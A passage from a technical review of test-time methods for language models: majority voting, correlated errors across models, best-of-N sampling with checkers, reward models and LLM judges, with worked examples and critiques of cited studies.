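| 9 | 99.9% | 2.0% | 80.3% | 79.7% | 98.2% |
| 21 | 100.0% | 0.1% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 99.9% |

Accuracy peaks at 80.5% with five samples and then falls towards 80%, the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. The peak comes early because voting has fixed nearly all the errors it can by the fifth sample, while on the hard questions additional samples are still outvoting correct answers that a single attempt would sometimes give.

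Five samples cost five times as much as one and add 4.5 points of accuracy. They also raise consistency over four tries from 52.5% to 77.3%, which may be worth paying for in repetitive work such as handling refunds. But the last column rises even faster. With 21 samples, the system gives the same answer four times in a row on practically every question, including the one-fifth that it gets wrong, so a user can't check an answer by repeating the question.

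The 80% limit assumes that each question has a single wrong answer. If the model's errors on the hard questions were spread evenly over eight wrong answers, each would turn up 10% of the time and the right answer 20% of the time, so a large enough vote would get every question right. Real errors usually fall between these two cases, and longer reasoning seems to make them match more often. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, keeping the weights the same, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. On the competition problems, the smaller model's wrong answers matched 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% with it, and the rate rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems where this matters, those a model got right in fewer than half of its samples, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average.

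### Making the samples differ

Voting helps only when the samples differ. The simplest way to vary them is to raise the temperature, but this also makes each sample more likely to be wrong. The 2022 study found similar gains from voting over a range of settings. It also found that sampling did better than varying the prompt. With LaMDA-137B, 40 samples from one prompt scored 27.7% on GSM8K, while 40 prompts that listed the same worked examples in different orders, each answered once at temperature zero, scored 19.2%. Some of the newest models don't let users change the temperature, so anyone who wants more variety has to change the prompt or the model.

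In principle, adding a second prompt can correct errors that more samples from the first cannot. Suppose the model in the worked example has another prompt that is just as good overall but has its weak 20% on different questions. If the samples are split evenly between the prompts, the right answer has an average chance of 55% on any question where one prompt is weak, so it becomes the most likely answer. Ten samples from one prompt give an accuracy of 80.3%. Five samples from each give 86.3%, and larger votes with the same split approach 100%. If the two prompts are weak on the same questions, mixing them does not change the accuracy.

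In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) tried this in AIMO 3, a competition that gave programs five hours on one graphics processor to solve 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The system ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b eight times per problem at temperature 1.0, and each attempt could write and run Python code. It stopped once four attempts agreed, and its vote gave more weight to confident attempts. Over 21 runs that used the same prompt for all eight attempts, it solved 39.3 problems on average.

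Nitarach then wrote three more prompts, which told the model to start with small cases, to work backwards from the constraints, or to classify the problem before solving it. The study covers at least 23 experiments, including these:

| Setup | Problems solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Original prompt for all eight attempts, 21 runs | 39.3 on average, from 34 to 42 |
| Five attempts with the original prompt, one with each of the others | 40 |
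| Three original, two small cases, two backwards, one classify | 40 |
| Two attempts with each prompt | 38 |
| Two attempts with each prompt, temperature 0.5 | 36 |
| Original prompt, temperature 0.5 | 38 |
| Original prompt, temperature 0.8 | 40 |
| Original prompt, temperature 1.2 | 37 |
| A prompt to write code first, for all eight attempts | 41, then 38, then 34 |
| Smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, eight attempts | 35, 28 and 30 |
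| Smaller model, 32 attempts | 26 |

No mix of prompts reliably beat the baseline. Nitarach concludes that more diversity lowers the score, but these results aren't enough to establish that. The 21 baseline runs had a standard deviation of 1.7 problems, so a single score of 38 or 40 could be due to chance. The code-first prompt looked like the best idea in the study after one run, but not after repeats. The drop in score from switching to the smaller model is much larger than the variation between runs. Giving that model 32 attempts made its results worse because each attempt had less time, and the accuracy of a single attempt fell from 61% to 52%.

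According to the organisers' analysis, 20 attempts by gpt-oss-120b included a correct answer for about 45.5 of the 50 problems. Much of the shortfall was therefore selection loss, where a correct answer was among the attempts but the vote did not choose it.

### How many samples the samples are worth

Nitarach's explanation for the failed mixes was that the attempts were already independent, so there was no correlation left for new prompts to remove. The argument uses a formula from survey statistics, usually credited to Leslie Kish. Interviewing five people from one household reveals less about a country than interviewing five strangers, because relatives tend to give similar answers. If r is the correlation between any two answers, N of them are worth

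N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones. The formula comes from the variance of a total. With N independent samples that are each right with probability s, the number of right ones has variance Ns(1 − s). Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (N − 1)r, which is the same loss of precision as having fewer samples. With r at 0.3, eight samples are worth 2.6, and no number of samples is worth more than 1/r, or 3.3.

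To find r, Nitarach took each problem on which the attempts disagreed and applied this estimator, where v of the N attempts were right and p̂ = v/N:

r̂ = [v(v − 1) / (N(N − 1)) − p̂²] / [p̂(1 − p̂)]

The first term is the share of pairs in which both attempts were right, and p̂² is what that share should be if the attempts were independent. All 19 values came out negative, and Nitarach took this as a sign that there was no correlation to remove. But the estimator can't give any other result. Substituting v/N for p̂ turns the top of the fraction into −v(N − v) / (N²(N − 1)) and the bottom into v(N − v) / N². Everything containing v cancels, which leaves

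r̂ = −1 / (N − 1).

Any split vote gives this value, whatever the attempts were like. The reported values of −0.5, −0.25, −0.167, −0.143, −0.1 and −0.067 match the formula for N = 3, 5, 7, 8, 11 and 16. If the software had made only four attempts at a problem and copied each one, the estimator would still have returned −0.143 for the eight. This happens because it compares the pairs with a success rate taken from the same few attempts. If five of eight attempts are right, only four of the other seven are right once one right attempt is set aside, so a right answer seems to make other right answers less likely. The competition scores are unaffected, but the negative correlations are a result of the arithmetic and don't show whether the attempts were independent.

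Nitarach may still be correct about the attempts. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed records of repeated sampling and found that one model's attempts at the same problem are almost independent of each other. The correlation appears when the data cover many problems, because some are easy for the model and others hard. In the worked example, the samples for any given question are fully independent, but two samples on a randomly chosen question are likely to be both right or both wrong. Bay and Yearick calculate r as the variance of the success rate across questions divided by s(1 − s). Here that is 0.0784 / 0.1824, or 0.43, so five samples are worth 1.8 and no number is worth more than 2.3.

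Those figures describe how well the samples measure the model's accuracy. A researcher who wants to know that accuracy learns more from a new question than from a sixth sample on an old one. Bay and Yearick stress that the figures don't describe how well a vote picks answers. Consider a model that is always right on 80% of questions and right 60% of the time on the rest. Its r is 0.35, so its samples on a question are never worth more than about 2.9 independent ones. Yet a large enough vote gets every question right, because the right answer is always the most common. In the worked example r is only slightly higher, but the vote's accuracy can't exceed 80.5%.

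### Voting across different models

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 indicates that different models share many weak spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another, with up to ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed, which is a problem for anyone hoping to combine the best models.

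Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so by the Kish formula the nine were worth 2.18 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The models all gave the same answer on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them.

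The panel's vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%. On two related tests, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Comparing the vote with the best model slightly favors the model, since Kohli could identify it only by checking the answers. The average panel member was right 67.5% of the time, so someone picking a model at random would have gained about 4.5 points on average by using the vote instead.

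Even when models' errors are independent, a vote can do worse than the best model if the others are much weaker. Take one model that is right 90% of the time and two that are right 70% of the time, on questions with two options. The majority of the three is right 86.8% of the time, because the weaker pair sometimes outvotes the strong one. Chen tested all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models. On average, the vote scored 10 points below the best member on a hard multiple-choice test and 2 points below it on an easier mix. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

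Adding more models to a vote doesn't help with questions that all of them get wrong. Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models, and all the models failed the same 17. Each graduate-level science question with four options was answered correctly by at least one model, but this may reflect lucky guesses, since with dozens of models one of them is likely to pick the right letter. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the science questions and asked for free-form answers, all the models failed the same ten.

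People often recommend pairing models from different families, such as a Llama model with a Qwen one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this on 15 open models judging true and false statements, reading each verdict from the model's internal activity. Pairing across families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A drop in correlation of this size has only a small effect on shared errors. If two models each accept 20% of false statements, both accept 9.8% at a correlation of 0.36, 8.2% at 0.26, and 4% if their errors are independent. A more accurate partner may help more than a more different one.

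Mixing models does seem to help when they are about equally good. Chen chose six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% and compared three answers from the best model with three answers from different models. Errors were correlated at 0.80 between samples from the same model and 0.42 between samples from different models. The mixed answers were 2.7 points more accurate on average over 60 ways of splitting the data, and at least one point more accurate in every split. On the competition mathematics problems, where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2.0 points and within the noise.

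## When the samples agree on a wrong answer

Voting returns the model's most common answer, which is wrong on some questions. Li and Long counted these questions on MATH-500, the same 500 competition problems that Althoubi used, by having gpt-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-7B answer each problem nine times. With gpt-4.1-mini, a wrong answer got more votes than the right one on 28.4% of the problems. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share was 27.2%. For both models, the right answer appeared among the nine samples but lost the vote on 6.6% of problems. On the other problems where a wrong answer won, about 21% of the total, the right answer never appeared, so even a perfect checker could not have picked it.

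Both models are small and weak by current standards. The four long-reasoning models in Althoubi's study got about 95% of single attempts right on the same problems, so the most common answer was wrong on fewer than 5% of them.

Running the vote again rarely exposes a wrong majority. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) tested this on planning tasks, where a model must choose tools and put the steps in a workable order, by looking at cases in which a wrong plan had beaten a correct one. With Qwen3.5-9B, the same wrong plan won again in a fresh run on 24 of 25 such tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, the best correct plan trailed the winner by more than two votes in 17 of 18 cases.

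### A study of 198 science questions

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often voting hurts accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level, four-option questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Two small models that do not reason at length, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question 64 times at a temperature of 0.7. Bahuguna explored 47 of the questions, published four predictions with numerical thresholds, and then tested them on the other 151. This pre-registration stops a researcher from fitting the predictions to the results.

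The first prediction was that voting over 64 samples would lower the chance of a right answer, compared with a single sample, on at least a third of the questions. It did so on 56.6% of the 198 questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Voting still raised average accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

Both results can hold because voting can raise average accuracy while lowering it on most questions, if the losses are small and the gains on the other questions are large. Suppose a model has a 15% chance of answering each of six questions correctly and a 60% chance on each of four others. Single attempts are right 33% of the time on average. A large vote is almost always wrong on the six and almost always right on the four, so its accuracy is about 40%.

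Having four options also limits how much voting can change accuracy on a question. If the right answer is not the most common, its share of the samples is below 50%, so voting can lower accuracy by at most 50 points. If the right answer is the most common, its share may be only just above 25%, so voting can raise accuracy by almost 75 points. Bahuguna's results fall within these limits. The largest losses were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama.

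Llama would get about 54 questions right on average with one attempt at each, while voting over 64 samples got 62 right and 136 wrong. On 130 of those 136, at least one sample was right, so voting removed the chance that a single attempt would have had. On the other six, no sample was right, so voting did no harm.

The 65.7% figure therefore reflects how seldom Llama knew the answer more than how much damage voting did, since a fall from 2% to zero counts the same as a fall from 46% to zero. Voting still slightly improves the chance of a correct answer to a question picked at random from this set. It hurts people who ask one of the 130 questions, and they could avoid the loss if they could tell that they had asked one.

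A system with the answer key could choose the best number of samples for each question. Bahuguna calculated that this would bring accuracy to 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. Those figures are too high because they use the same samples to choose the number and to score the choice. After correcting for this, Bahuguna estimated that perfect choices would add 10 to 12 percentage points to Qwen's single-attempt accuracy and 11 to 14 to Llama's.

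### Three warning signs that failed

Bahuguna then looked for a way to identify the harmful votes without the answer key. The simplest is to measure agreement, the share of samples that give the most common answer. The table shows how often that answer was right at each level of agreement.

| Agreement among the 64 samples | Qwen: questions | Qwen: right | Llama: questions | Llama: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
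| 25% to 50% | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 75% to 100% | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

Qwen's answers were more likely to be right when its samples strongly agreed, but almost half of those answers were still wrong. For Llama, agreement did not predict whether an answer was right. The small drop in its last row is within the noise, since one more right answer there would have put that row above the first.

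Bahuguna also tested an automatic rule based on agreement. The system drew eight samples and returned their most common answer if at least 75% of them agreed. Otherwise it voted over all 64. The rule scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, each 0.1 percentage points below always voting over 64. It had little chance of doing better, because it always returned the most common answer among either 8 or 64 samples. When that answer is wrong, only returning a different one could help, so the table is better evidence about agreement than the rule's scores are.

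Bahuguna does not explain why agreement failed. Althoubi proposes that long reasoning makes wrong answers match more often, but that cannot be the cause here because neither of Bahuguna's models reasoned at length. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used some runs on a question to estimate which wrong answers a model tends to give, then checked how much of the wrong agreement in its other runs this tendency would produce. On GPQA Diamond, it accounted for 81% to 93% of GPT-4.1's wrong agreement and nearly all of the wrong agreement in five open models. So most wrong agreement comes from a stable leaning towards one wrong answer on each question, though this does not explain where the leaning comes from.

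Guessing probably explains part of this too. Suppose a model either knows the answer or picks one of the four options blindly. If it knows a share K of the answers, its accuracy is K + (1 − K)/4. Llama's votes were right 31.3% of the time, which gives a K of about 8%. By this estimate, about 45 of its 62 right votes were lucky guesses, as were about 42 of Qwen's 73. A model can repeat a blind pick as consistently as an answer it knows, so agreement cannot separate the two. The assumption is crude, because GPQA's wrong options are designed to be tempting, but it suggests that a four-option test of weak models is close to the worst case for judging answers by agreement.

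The second sign was entropy, which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and high when many tokens are about equally likely. Bahuguna averaged it over every token in a sample, hoping that a low average would mark a reliable answer. But an average Qwen sample had 602 tokens, only one of which was the answer letter. The average entropy was 0.2232 for the whole text and 0.2237 without the answer letter, while the letter's own average was 0.0536. The average over the whole sample therefore measured how predictable the prose was. A rule that used it to choose between a vote of four and a vote of 64 did not improve on a single sample for Qwen or on the full vote for Llama.

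The third sign used only the answer letter. Bahuguna drew a new set of 12,672 samples from Qwen and recorded the answer-token margin, which is the log-probability of the chosen letter minus that of the next most likely letter. A system could discount samples that disagree with the majority if their margins were small. But on questions kept back for this test, the typical margin in such samples was at least 20.4, so the model favored its letter over the next most likely one by odds of hundreds of millions to one. Bahuguna infers that the reasoning text has already settled the answer by the time the model writes the letter. The uncertainty would then lie in which line of reasoning the model writes, which the margin does not measure.

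The margin is slightly informative when comparing samples from different questions. Across all questions, 82.0% of right samples had a margin above 10, compared with 76.2% of wrong ones. Among samples for the same question, the difference was −1.4 points (uncertainty range −5.0 to +2.2), so the margin did not help with choosing between conflicting samples.

Bahuguna has since revised the study twice. The first version explained the failures of both agreement and entropy by saying that confidence does not track correctness. Bahuguna withdrew that explanation after finding that the entropy average did not measure confidence in the answer. The latest version also marks as unsupported three results about estimating the best number of samples from a few samples, because they did not hold up reliably when Bahuguna repeated the calculation with different random draws. The results on how often voting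 hurts still stand.

The margin result rests on Qwen alone. In an attempted repeat with a second model, 29% of the samples hit the token limit, and Bahuguna chose not to score the rest. The study also has no results for long-reasoning models. One was not available from the hosting company, and two others used so many tokens on reasoning that they often gave no answer within the limits the budget allowed.

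### Voting on whether a solution is correct

Voting is also used when models grade solutions. In *Beyond the Answer Key*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) gave three open models worked solutions to equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. Each model had to judge whether the final answer was right and whether every step was valid, and to identify the first wrong step. Half of the 2,160 test solutions followed the usual route, and the rest took unusual routes, such as doubling both sides before collecting terms. Some solutions in each half contained an error.

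On the altered solutions, the accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in judging final answers fell from 76.3% with one attempt to 32.0% with a vote of seven. For the other two models, accuracy fell from 71.7% to 34.4% (Qwen3-14B) and from 67.9% to 25.0% (Phi-4-Reasoning). Mazdarani and Toxtli conclude that the models had learned a bias against unfamiliar steps and that voting reinforced it.

Voting can't explain most of this fall. The single attempt used temperature zero and the seven samples used 0.3, so the temperature changed as well as the number of samples. If the seven samples are independent, a vote that is right 32% of the time on yes-or-no questions implies that a single sample is right at most about 46% of the time on average. That is 30 points below the 76.3% at temperature zero, so at least 30 of the 44 lost points must come from the change in sampling or some other difference between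 the two set-ups. Comparing the vote with single samples at 0.3 would show the effect of voting.

The clearest example of voting strengthening a model's bias comes from Phi-4-Reasoning after training on labelled examples. With one attempt, it detected invalid steps in 35% of the altered solutions with a wrong final answer and in 51% of those that reached the right answer despite an error in the middle. With seven votes, it accepted every solution, valid or not. Voting helped Qwen3-14B after the same training, raising its success at finding the first wrong step in altered solutions from 44.9% to 81.7%. The change of temperature also affects these comparisons, and each comes from a single training run.

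The vote also produced contradictory judgments, because the software counted each of the three replies separately. On valid solutions with unusual steps, the winning reply for gpt-oss-20b was "no wrong step" in 95.8% of cases but "valid" in only 18.6%. Scattered errors could cause this. If three of seven samples find no error and the other four each blame a different step, "no wrong step" wins with three votes, but "invalid" wins the yes-or-no question by four to three.

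### Where agreement does track correctness

Agreement is a much better guide on problems with many possible answers, where wrong answers can scatter more widely. Althoubi measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had more agreement behind it than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a useless signal would score 50%. The two Qwen3 models scored between 92% and 96% on competition mathematics, and between 81% and 89% on four other benchmarks combined. Agreement was slightly more informative with reasoning switched off. Another model, Gemma-3-12B, scored 60.5% on GPQA Diamond alone. Althoubi calculated that about half of that model's right answers were lucky guesses, and that no signal taken from its own output could have scored above 73.5%.

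*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) is the largest audit of agreement. In a graduate course, 53 participants wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family, for a total of 265,000 samples. Agreement and correctness were positively but weakly correlated in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and test, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59 (0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one). The correlation was higher on AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers from 0 to 999, than on GPQA Diamond.

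The full GPT-4.1 agreed with itself most, but its agreement was the least useful signal of whether an answer was correct. At least 80% of its samples agreed on 77% of the GPQA results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. At the same level of agreement, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini was wrong 28% of the time when the prompt asked for written-out reasoning. Ding cautions that the answer key may be wrong for some questions, which would make the models look worse than they are.

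Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. Ding reran 48 questions with the options shuffled. GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer kept the same content across the orderings on only 35% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although that drop is uncertain with so few questions. When every sample gets the options in the same order, the samples can agree because the model favors certain positions. Shuffling the options between samples is an easy way to remove some of that false agreement.

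How a model was trained also affects whether agreement among its samples indicates a correct answer. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) compared models trained by different methods on problems unlike those in their training. With one method, the most common answer was right 60% of the time when agreement was just above 60%, and 89% of the time when agreement was strongest. With another, accuracy fell from 53% to 43% as agreement rose over the same range. An agreement threshold that works for one version of a model may therefore fail for the next, so it needs to be tested on each version using questions with known answers.

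### Newer models

Stronger models make fewer errors, but a larger share of their remaining errors may repeat. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from four sets of finance problems. For each test they made three altered versions, for instance by rewording the question, translating it or adding irrelevant detail, and scored how well the answers agreed from 0 to 1.

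| Agreement score | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Low agreement was a useful warning, since answers with low agreement were wrong about six times as often as those with high agreement. But 60% of the wrong answers had high agreement (the first row), because nearly all answers did. Keeping only the high-agreement answers would cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, with no further warning about the remaining errors. For 78% of the wrong answers in that row, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question. Asking the other company's model helped less than it would have if the two models' errors had been independent. Both models were consistently wrong on 159 of the 4,264 items they shared, compared with about 45 expected from independent errors.

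Ding found a similar pattern in a small check of Claude models on 48 GPQA questions, with ten samples per question. On 88% of the questions, at least eight of Claude Opus 4.7's ten samples agreed, and the majority answer was wrong on 36% of those. For the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6, the majority answer was wrong on 20% of the questions with that level of agreement.

Some newer models' answers vary little or not at all between samples, so voting has little effect. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash made each of 30 decisions about legal documents twelve times and never changed an answer. Claude Sonnet 5 varied a little, and a vote of three raised its score on those decisions from 82.5% to 82.9%. On 93 other decisions, a vote across three versions of the request lowered its score from 84.7% to 84.1%. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) had eight reasoning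 models answer questions from the American law school entrance exam five times each and found that voting made no meaningful difference. GPT-5 answered 98.8% of 1,037 questions correctly in a single attempt.

Voting also has little room to improve the newest models' accuracy on easy questions. A vote over four attempts can add at most the gap between accuracy and coverage over those attempts. In the *Humanity's First Exam* results from Kelly and colleagues, that gap was 0.1 points for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort, 1.4 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 2.8 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

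## Picking the best sample with a checker

A vote returns the most common answer, so it can miss a right answer among the samples, as it did in the AIMO 3 competition. A checker examines each sample, so it can pick a right answer that appears only once in 16 samples.

In best-of-N sampling, the model answers the question N times, and a checker accepts, rejects or scores each sample. The system then returns an accepted sample or the one with the highest score.

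### How coverage grows

On a single question, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the success rate of one sample and N is the number of samples. If p is 10%, every extra sample multiplies the chance of having no right answer by 0.9.

Coverage over a whole test grows more slowly, because some questions are much harder than others. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, had an average success rate of 27% on 128 competition mathematics problems. If every problem had that success rate, ten samples would give a coverage of 96%. Coverage calculated from each problem's own success rate was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, show that putting the average success rate into the formula can overstate coverage but never understate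 it.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 samples per problem. On the same 128 problems, the model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. For most models and tests, coverage c roughly followed a power law:

−log(c) ≈ aN^(−b)

The positive constants a and b depend on the model and the test. When coverage is high, −log(c) is close to the share of unsolved problems.

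The average failure rate across many questions falls as a power law in the number of samples, even though the chance of failure on any single question falls exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to the hardest questions. If success rates per sample are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, the average chance that N samples all fail is 1/(N + 1), so nine samples leave 10% of the questions unsolved and 99 samples leave 1%. On a single question with a 50% success rate, nine samples leave only a 0.2% chance of failure. The easy questions are soon solved, so the remaining failures come mostly from questions with success rates near zero.

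More generally, if the density of success rates p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the unsolved share falls as N^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in coverage indicates many nearly impossible questions, and a smaller b means more of them. When b is 0.3, halving the unsolved share takes about ten times as many samples.

Coverage on mathematics tests counts any sample whose final answer matches the key, so some of the matches could be luck. Brown and colleagues read 105 matching samples from school-level problems and found valid reasoning in 96. On the problems the model solved at most 10% of the time, the reasoning was valid in 11 of 15 samples, and three of the other four came from a problem whose answer key was wrong. Most of the rare right answers therefore came from sound reasoning that a good checker could recognise.

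### A worked example with 16 samples

Suppose that 10% of a model's samples on a question are right and the system draws 16. Coverage, the chance that at least one sample is right, is 1 − 0.9^16, or 81.5%. The checker passes 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and the system returns one of the samples that passed at random.

The checker gives the correct verdict on 95% of samples, but only 67.9% of the samples it passes are right, because most samples are wrong. Out of 1,000 samples, it passes 95 of the 100 right ones and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so 95 of the 140 it passes are right. There is also a 9.0% chance (0.86^16) that none of the 16 samples passes, which leaves the system with nothing to return. Its accuracy is therefore 67.9% × 91.0%, or 61.8%.

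Iyengar proves the general formula. If a is the chance that a sample is both right and passed, and s is the chance that it is passed at all, accuracy on the question is

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so accuracy cannot exceed a/s, the share of passed samples that are correct. The table compares the checker above with one that passes only 1% of wrong answers.

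| Samples | Coverage | Accuracy, 5% false passes | Accuracy, 1% false passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 30.7% | 32.5% |
| 16 | 81.5% | 61.8% | 75.6% |
| 32 | 96.6% | 67.3% | 88.6% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 67.9% | 91.3% |

When the checker passes 5% of wrong answers, going from 32 samples to 64 doubles the compute and raises accuracy by 0.6 points. Cutting that rate to 1% raises the accuracy ceiling to 95/104, or 91.3%, which is out of reach with the original checker, however many samples are drawn.

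At 16 samples the selection loss is 19.7 points. About 18 of those come from wrong answers that the checker passes, and fewer than two from right answers that it rejects. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, a 2025 study of combining several weak checkers, points out that with many samples it is acceptable for a checker to miss some right answers as long as the answers it passes are reliable. A strict checker that passes only half of the right answers and 0.5% of the wrong ones would score 54.3% with 16 samples, worse than the original checker. With 64 samples it would score 89.2%, against 67.9% for the original.

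The ceiling also depends on how hard the question is. For the original checker, it is 95% on a question that the model gets right half the time and 16.1% on one that it gets right 1% of the time. A pass that comes only after many failures is therefore suspicious, because the failures suggest a hard question. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found that, on mathematics problems, the share of false passes rose with the number of attempts a model needed to get its first pass.

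Best-of-N can greatly raise accuracy without making a system consistent. In the example, accuracy rises from 10% to 61.8%, but the chance that four separate best-of-N runs all give the right answer is only 14.6%.

### Tests and proof checkers

Software that checks answers by fixed rules usually makes the fewest errors. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of its logic, so false passes are very rare and accuracy stays close to coverage. The remaining risk is that the formal statement does not match the original question.

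Tests for a program are less complete, because they try only some of the possible inputs. Brown and colleagues had DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fix reported bugs from software projects in the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. With one attempt per bug, the model fixed 15.9% of them. With 250 attempts per bug, at least one attempt worked for 56%. The benchmark's own tests checked the attempts, so the 56% is coverage. A programmer with a new bug often has no test that can confirm a fix.

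Tests can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the bugs had test suites that gave different results when run repeatedly on the same fix. They also examined 122 problems from CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, and found that the official tests rejected official solutions to 35 of them. Some of these problems allowed several correct outputs, but the tests accepted only one.

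False passes matter more when a checker picks from many samples. On three programming benchmarks, Iyengar found that wrong programs from stronger models passed the tests more often than wrong programs from weaker models. This is probably because a stronger model's mistakes are confined to unusual inputs, which a short test suite misses. A test suite that is good enough for one model may therefore need more cases for a stronger one.

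### Reward models

Reward models can score answers that no program can check. A whole-answer reward model gives a complete sample one score. A step-level reward model scores each step, and the software combines the scores, for instance by multiplying them. If ten steps each have a 98% chance of being right, the product is 82%. If the chance for one step falls to 30%, the product is 25%, so a single bad step can give a low score to a sample that otherwise reads well. Training a step-level model takes more data, because it needs examples of good and bad steps.

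Brown and colleagues used a whole-answer reward model on mathematics problems, either to pick the highest-scoring sample or to weight votes by score. Both methods, like a plain vote, levelled off at around 100 samples. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the largest gain in accuracy among the three methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%, while coverage rose by more than 15 points. The reward model was a general one from 2024, so a better one might make more use of extra samples, but the result shows how much coverage a weak scorer can leave unused.

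### Language models as judges

An ordinary language model can also act as the checker. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* with 37 open models and nine tests. The checker read a question and an answer, reasoned in writing and replied "correct" or "incorrect". In one experiment, the system drew new answers until the checker accepted one, up to a limit of ten attempts.

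Their main measure is verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the accuracy of a single attempt. In the 16-sample example it would be 67.9 − 10, or 57.9 points. This is the most that unlimited retries could add on a single question, but on a test with questions of mixed difficulty it can overestimate the improvement. Take two questions that a model gets right 90% and 10% of the time, with the same checker as before. Across both questions, 95% of the accepted answers are right. Retrying until acceptance would give 99.4% on the easy question and 67.9% on the hard one, an average of 83.6%. The 95% figure is higher because most of the accepted answers come from the easy question. Verifier gain still predicted well which pairings of solver and judge would improve most.

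Models gained least from judging their own answers, more from judging answers by other models in the same family, and most from judging answers by a different family. Better solvers also accepted more of their own and their family's wrong answers. This fits the earlier Monty Hall example. Lu and colleagues also suggest that a separate check by the same model adds less when the model already checks its work in its answer. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models did so in 96% and 73% of their answers, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

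Using more judges doesn't always help either. Iyengar found that about a third of the wrong answers on the MATH-500 problems got past at least six of eight language-model judges. Suppose each judge accepts right answers 95% of the time, accepts a plausible 20% of wrong answers 75% of the time, and always rejects the other wrong answers. One judge then accepts 15% of wrong answers, while a majority of three accepts 16.9% of wrong answers and 99.3% of right ones. On a question where 10% of samples are right, the ceiling falls from 41.3% with one judge to 39.5% with three, and to 35.7% with an unlimited number.

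Iyengar shows that extra judges lower the ceiling exactly when they multiply the rate of false passes by more than they multiply the rate of true passes. Real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA.

### Comparing samples in pairs

A judge that scores answers one at a time often gives high marks to nearly all of them. *V1* (Singh, Li et al., 2026) describes a programming problem on which a small Qwen3 model gave a perfect score to 12 of its own 16 solutions, only four of which were right. The system then returned a program that was too slow. When the same model compared the solutions two at a time, it ranked a faster, correct one highest.

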